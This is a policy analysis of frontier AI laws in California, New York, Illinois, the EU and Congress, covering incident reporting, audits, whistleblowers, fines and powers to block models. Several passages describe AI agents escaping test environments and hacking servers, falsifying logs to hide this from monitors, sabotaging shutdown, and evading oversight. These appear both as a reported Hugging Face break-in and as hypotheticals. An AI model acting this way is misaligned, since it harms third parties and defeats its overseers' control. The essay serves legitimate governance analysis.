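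Only the EU punishes failure to meet an outside standard. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, measures against systemic risks and adequate cybersecurity. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties also apply to developers that have not signed it.

Suppose a company publishes a framework admitting that it protects its model weights with a single password. In California, the attorney general would have few grounds for a case, because the company disclosed its practice and followed it. In the EU, the company would be in breach, because one password is not adequate security.

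The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, under which a company may sell a poor investment if it describes it truthfully. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is fair against writing test scores into a statute, but less persuasive against a general duty such as adequate security, which can stay the same while practices improve.

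Punishing developers for broken promises can encourage them to promise less. New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, while California asks only how the developer "approaches" it. Developers can also change their promises. All three states give them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so on a literal reading, a developer could weaken a commitment, launch a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

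### One break-in under four laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is testing a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2027 the model's agents escape from the test environment, break into another firm's servers and copy files that help them finish their task. The company notices the same day. Nobody is hurt, but the other firm spends $40 million on repairs.

California requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

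- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury. Here nobody touched the weights.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The damage is 4% of that.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. The company did lose control, but without injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

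The company has nothing to report unless the agents deceived its own monitors. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so without such deception their 72-hour deadlines never start.

If the agents had also falsified logs to hide the escape from the company, the last definition might apply. The company would then have until 4 March to report in New York and Illinois, and until 16 March in California. If training the model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not be a frontier model, and none of the three states would require a report, whatever the agents had hidden.

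The company might still have broken its own framework. If it had promised to run hacking tests only in sealed environments but left one connected to the internet, the attorney general of California or New York could sue. Illinois could not sue until 2028. But an attorney general would first have to learn about the break-in, which the company had no duty to report.

Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes serious harm to property, and $40 million of damage probably qualifies. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the company would have to tell the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories of the code of practice promise a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If the model was unreleased, the company could point out that the Act generally excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover tests in real-world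 conditions, and the Commission might reply that running agents on someone else's servers was such a test.

### The first year of SB 53

California faced a similar case in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That result follows from choices legislators made in 2025. Amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law now excludes most near misses, which aviation regulators collect because they reveal weaknesses before anyone dies.

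Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter SB 1047 in 2024 instead of vetoing it. In August, OpenAI also asked for more regulation, calling on California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

*Trust but Verify*, a November report from Carnegie by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to avoid the risks of entrenching bad rules by acting early and leaving people exposed by waiting. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that, after a year, California still needs better means of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for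 AI that fully automates AI research.

This suggests that California has implemented trust faster than verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 does not give it inspectors or a right to enter a company. The public has also had little chance to judge, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of these reports every year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. If the first incident summary is nearly empty, the Hugging Face case will be a reason to consider whether the definition of an incident is too narrow before concluding that little went wrong.

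### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office began enforcement with few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in had just shown that the Office might learn little unless it asked for information. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

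On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Requests are the mildest of the Office's powers, but the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect or misleading answer. By mid-October the rules faced their first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

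Questioning several developers at once was a sensible way for a small team to begin, because it lets the Office compare their answers and choose where to investigate further. But 36 people cannot re-test every important model, so the Office will depend heavily on what developers and their staff tell it.

### Yearly audits

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits. A large developer must hire an outside firm every year to check its compliance, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

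The audit report must list the auditors and any conflicts of interest, describe material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The attorney general can ask for the report, but the law lets the developer redact that copy too. Officials may therefore learn that a developer departed from its framework but not which safeguard it skipped.

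Illinois auditors check whether a developer has done what its framework and the law require. They do not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company that promises little could get an excellent report. Yearly audits can also find problems too late. Auditors who visit in January might learn from the records that AI agents had escaped the previous March, long after anyone could have contained them. Even so, a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep honest records all year.

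California nearly had a similar rule. A draft preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. The state has since chosen voluntary audits. Under SB 813, it will approve independent verification organisations, and a developer that hires one can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm from AI. The audit will be relevant to liability but will not decide it, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A separate law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029, though developers do not have to hire one. According to DLA Piper (2026), Virginia officials are studying verification organisations, and a separate proposal would have the federal government license them.

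### Inspectors inside the company

A resident inspector could have learned of the March break-in on the day it happened. The United States already uses such inspectors at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives them on-site offices and free access to the plant, and limits their time at each plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

AI has no equivalent with legal powers yet. METR worked inside Anthropic and Transluce is working inside OpenAI, but both by agreement and without the power to issue orders or fines. In September Governor Newsom told California's agencies to prepare recommendations on embedded auditors, compulsory verification and wider incident reporting. Moses points out that a new California law normally takes effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent, so any duty to admit inspectors may not apply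 for a while.

Nuclear inspection is an encouraging precedent for giving inspectors access to AI companies, but less so for whether they would have the expertise to judge what they find. A reactor has known operating limits, so an inspector can compare a gauge reading with the limit in the licence. An inspector at an AI company would often have to decide whether a strange result was a bug, a poor test or a warning, without an agreed limit to compare it with. At first, inspectors would be most useful for checking simpler things, such as whether a test environment was really sealed and whether the company had reported everything it should.

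### Employees who speak up

Outsiders usually learn what a company is hiding only if an employee tells them. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and show the reports to directors every quarter. They do not have to show a report to a director accused in it.

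Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who works on the company's payment system and sees falsified safety results is probably not covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation to the government.

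A covered employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. According to Wilson Sonsini, employees can bring these cases themselves, but only the attorney general can sue for the other penalties. Illinois has similar protections from 2027. New York's RAISE Act has none. The EU offers a confidential reporting tool to people who work with AI developers.

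A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of how far California's protection extends. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 9 October the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

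It is unclear from those accounts who is right, but even if the researchers' version is correct, SB 53 may not help them much. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR, a private organisation, is not on that list. The law would have protected the same warning if a covered employee had given it to CAISI, a federal agency. A lawsuit might therefore depend on whether the three had also reported a danger or a violation inside the company, and whether that contributed to their dismissal.

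Developers have a legitimate interest in controlling what confidential information their staff share, even with evaluators they have invited in, because staff could otherwise pass on trade secrets and claim it was safety work. Legislators could accommodate this interest by protecting only what employees tell approved evaluators about catastrophic risk, and by requiring the evaluators to keep it confidential. Without some protection of this kind, a worried employee may answer an evaluator's direct questions cautiously.

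### Whether the fines are large enough

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when its gain G exceeds the fine F multiplied by the probability p of having to pay it. The fine deters the company only if

p × F > G

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $20 million by launching a week early without the safeguards its framework requires. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would still be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. The attorney general would have to prove more than 20 violations to make the early launch a loss, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. In New York or Illinois, it would take eight violations, one fined $1 million and seven fined $3 million each.

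In Europe, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If it stood to gain €20 million by breaking the rules, a 3.4% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it.

State fines look even smaller beside what developers spend. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every 13 minutes. Legislators had considered larger fines. SB 53's maximum was once $10 million, and the RAISE Act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At the estimated rate, Anthropic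 would spend $10 million in a little over two hours.

Small fines can work when compliance is cheap. Even a modest penalty gives a large company a reason to publish a transparency report on time, because the report costs it very little. But delaying a model, or admitting to a break-in shortly before a stock market listing, can cost far more than $1 million, so the states' fines are the weakest deterrent when a developer is most tempted to break its promises.

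A company has other reasons to comply. If a court found that it had lied about safety, customers might leave and shareholders might sue. These losses could easily exceed the fine, but they depend on the case becoming public. Even then, one violation may not be enough to make a large bank switch from a model it relies on.

The fines European law allows are large enough, but they may take years to become final. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the last appeal ended in 2024. A frontier model can go out of date within months. New York and Illinois already have a quicker kind of penalty, a fine of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. If they set a daily fine as a share of revenue and applied it to broken safety promises as well, the total fine would keep rising for as long as the developer kept profiting from the breach.

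## The power to block a release, and the limits on it

A developer that can afford its fines can keep a dangerous model running. A blocking power removes that option by letting a public authority order the developer to stop.

A refusal before release keeps the public from using a model at all. The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 had this effect for about two weeks, although no official issued a formal refusal. The downside of a refusal is easy to overlook because people don't miss a tool they have never had.

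A recall withdraws a model that people already use, as the June order did with Fable. Some will have built their work around it, so they notice the loss at once. A recall cannot take back answers the model has already given or weights that people have downloaded.

A pause in training stops a company from developing a model further or, in some proposals, from using it internally. It is the only one of these powers that applies to a model the company never intends to sell. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot see a training run.

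An order to correct a fault leaves the model available but requires a repair, such as a better classifier, by a certain date. This disrupts users the least, but it only works if somebody knows what the fault is and how to fix it.

### The argument for a blocking power

The case for giving the government such a power has three premises:

1. Some releases cause harm that no penalty can repair.
2. Officials can recognise those releases in time to stop them.
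3. Officials will use the power only against those releases.

Irreparable harm is a real possibility, but mostly for certain kinds of release. Fines and orders cannot bring back the victims of an engineered disease or retrieve weights that thousands of people have copied, so only the power to refuse a release beforehand helps in those cases. But the developer of a hosted model that is good at hacking can switch it off within hours, so a fast recall would prevent much of the damage if somebody noticed the misuse early. This supports a narrow power to refuse releases and a broader one to recall or correct models.

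Recognising the danger in time is harder. A few successful runs can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but no test yet shows reliably whether it would escape control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would give officials some help by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report on them at least every six months. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The hiring requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company could release a dangerous model before any such organisation had looked at it.

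The premise about trust is the weakest. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Even well-meaning officials have a reason to block too much, because the public will blame them for a catastrophe but hardly for a delayed product. The argument therefore works only if the law makes the power hard to misuse.

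### What Congress has in front of it

Several federal proposals would create or prepare for a blocking power. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | State law | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | No release ban reported; fines of up to $1 million a day | Breach of safety requirements | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
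| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Displaces frontier transparency, audit and incident rules | Introduced as H.R. 9925; sent to two committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Homeland Security Secretary | A "covered incident" has occurred | No preemption clause | Introduced as H.R. 9917 |
| Senate draft, September | The government; details under negotiation | Model judged unsafe | Displaces state AI laws | No text when reported |
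| Cantwell framework, October | Enforcement left open | Breach of NIST standards | No position reported | Principles only |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | Dangerous model | Keeps stronger state laws | New text from Representative Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | Keeps stronger state laws | House discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Release needs approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Introduced in the Senate |
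| Amodei's outline, November | The government | Risky training | Not among its five principles | Outline for legislators |

The first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have made large developers publish safety frameworks, much as California does. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it came out of months of negotiation between Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan wrote that she came to support a bill because of Mythos. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which added emergency orders. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

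Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could therefore recall a model or pause its training, as well as block its release. An order could also be partial, such as one forbidding public access to a model unless a particular safeguard was running.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, objects that the bill would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. A developer would have to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, but an emergency order would require a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The post is right about how large the harm must be, but the bill is less strict than it seems about how soon the harm must be expected. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic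 risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, while the harm could be years away. A Secretary could use that wording to justify an emergency order against almost any model with serious weapons or hacking skills.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by contrast, the Homeland Security Secretary could act only after a covered incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage also counts. Officials therefore could not block a release merely because a test result was alarming.

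Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced that bill the same week OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. The bill might not cover the break-in, because it applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI was evaluating its models at the time. Officials could argue that the break-in is covered because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A court might accept either reading, and that ambiguity is a serious flaw in a bill meant for emergencies.

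The Secretary would act through the director of CISA. By June CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Its remaining staff would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether a model had escaped control.

Less is known about the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, published her own principles, which call for closer review of models that have dangerous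 capabilities or could improve themselves past their safety controls. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties might be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

The newest bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would be a true licensing law. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately under SAFE, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which several generations of models would come out.

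None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a bill would still have to survive a veto by an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

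### State laws under a federal one

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said this would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

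The July FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws such as those on fraud. They could not set their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Whistleblower protection is not among the barred requirements, so California's rules on that would probably survive.

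In some respects the federal duties would be stronger than the state ones they replaced. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so a company whose agents escaped and broke into another firm's servers would have to report it within 72 hours. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately towards the fines. But under the July text, preemption would start immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, California could not enforce its framework rules and the federal ones would not yet bind anyone. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

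Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. This is persuasive for the power to block a model, because if every state could recall one, a developer would need the approval of the most cautious state, and no state has the intelligence services to judge a foreign threat. The argument is much weaker for disclosure, since a company can send the same incident report to Washington and Sacramento at little extra cost, and a state may act on it when federal officials do not. The bills now under discussion mostly follow this division, as they would create a federal power to block models without overriding stronger state laws.

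### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Dario Amodei's call for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but that its power should not be "overly broad or heavy-handed". On 12 June, the government shut off access to Anthropic's models by other means.

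*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for the pace of frontier development. The legislation would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

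If nothing else slowed the developer down, that wait would allow about four to six such steps a year. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, Parekh writes, which would allow 26. The voluntary rule is much weaker than the proposed law, presumably because a company that waited three months when its competitors didn't would fall behind.

Amodei's main reason is that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He thinks developers should slow down enough to make those choices carefully, now that AI is passing human ability in one field after another. He opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible, expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

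David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic could gain from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. A speed limit might also protect its lead if every developer had to wait equally long. But if only developers at the frontier had to wait, the rule would help their competitors catch up, so this part of the charge depends on which developers legislators decide to cover.

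*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, though Axios notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Sacks could answer that agreement on rules among large companies is a sign of regulatory capture, but shared alarm would explain it equally well. The contents of a law are better evidence. The most expensive duties in the July FRONTIER Act fall only on the largest developers, the opposite of what a large company would write to keep out small ones.

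Capture can also happen after a law passes, when companies or other people put pressure on the officials who run it. The Brennan Center cites press reports that Sacks, who had already left his White House post, got Trump to delay the June executive order and dropped his opposition when officials shortened the review. Requiring officials to log and publish such contacts would help against pressure from either.

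### Limits on the government

Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, but that the government's own power to sanction those companies has few clear limits. The Center for American Progress, which is usually far from Cato politically, reaches a similar conclusion. It wants any temporary power to restrict models to be subject to disclosure and court review, and it suggests a possible override by Congress.

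The power to block a release needs a basis in statute, and the statute has to stop officials from bypassing it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model as an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed on that ground by other means would be unenforceable. But officials choose which ground to cite, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the June controls by the risk of military-intelligence use. A future Secretary could send almost the same letter and argue that the emergency section does not apply. The Center for American Progress would prevent this by applying its proposed limits to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used".

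Both July bills require some explanation for an order, but they differ on how long an order can last. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. With three renewals, the two orders could last 405 days in total, long enough to make most models obsolete. Congress could require a judge's approval for any renewal after the first. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit, so an order could outlast the emergency unless the Secretary or a court ended it.

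The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies better access to the courts than the FRONTIER Act does. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. This would prevent a judge from halting an urgent order on the first day, but it could also leave a mistaken order in force for up to 45 days.

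Congress would receive a copy of every FRONTIER Act order within three days, along with the basis for it. This is probably the most useful check in the first weeks, because the public might see nothing until a final order. Congress could not easily override an order, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot undo an executive decision by its own vote alone. It would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. If orders instead expired unless Congress extended them, the president would need Congress's support to keep them in force.

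Neither bill covers equal treatment in much detail. The Center for American Progress imagines a president restricting one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. A written finding about the first model would not reveal this unequal treatment. The Secretary should also have to list comparable models and explain why the order does not cover them. A court, or a rival worried about being restricted next, could then compare the reasons.

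Protecting lawful expression is harder, because American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In a related case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is more a warning to the government than a precedent. The main danger with AI is that officials might approve a model only if it avoids certain political views. The Center for American Progress finds this easy to imagine, given the administration's order against "woke AI".

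The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk offers some protection against orders that block a model because of its opinions. It covers help with weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, and models that evade control, so a model's opinions would not be a lawful ground. But an official could cite hacking in an order meant to punish speech. The bill allows early court access for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A company that claims a particular order is retaliatory might not qualify, and would then have to wait. Congress should let companies bring such claims before a judge immediately, and should forbid officials to make release depend on the viewpoints a model expresses in lawful answers.

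### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

If the July text of the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June 2026, when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it might not have covered them. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders do not know whether these two were. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If the models fell below it, neither the bill's emergency power nor the limits on that power would have applied, and Lutnick could have sent the same export-control letter.

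If the models were above it, Lutnick could have used the emergency section by making a preliminary determination that they presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's argument that other AI models could produce the same exploit demonstration would not have helped much, because under the bill, information available only from other foundation models does not count. Its argument that the flaws were minor and already known would have been stronger, because Lutnick would have had to explain why a bypass that exposed such flaws might lead to a catastrophe.

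He would also have had to give Anthropic notice, a chance to fix the fault and a chance to be heard, or explain in writing why there was no time. The bill sets no minimum period, so officials might have claimed that their phone call and 90-minute deadline were enough.

The bill would have changed the order's contents by requiring Lutnick to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restriction and identify any repair that would satisfy him. Anthropic spent part of June negotiating those conditions. The bill would have allowed him to limit the order to Fable's public service and leave Mythos 5 with its vetted partners, but would not have required him to.

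Members of Congress would have had the order and its basis by 15 June, three days before four of them wrote to ask for the facts behind it. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to apply for a hearing, and could have seen the information Lutnick relied on. It could also have asked him to rescind the order as soon as its new classifier was ready, and he would have had 14 days to answer.

The order would have expired by 27 July unless he replaced it with a final one. He actually withdrew the controls on 30 June, so the time limit would not have brought Fable back any sooner. The courts would probably have helped less than they did, because Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, would have been challenging a provisional order that no court could yet review on ordinary grounds.

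The AI Kill Switch Act would not have authorized the Homeland Security Secretary to shut Fable down, because, on the public evidence, no covered incident had occurred. But the bill does not restrict other powers, so Lutnick could still have sent his letter.
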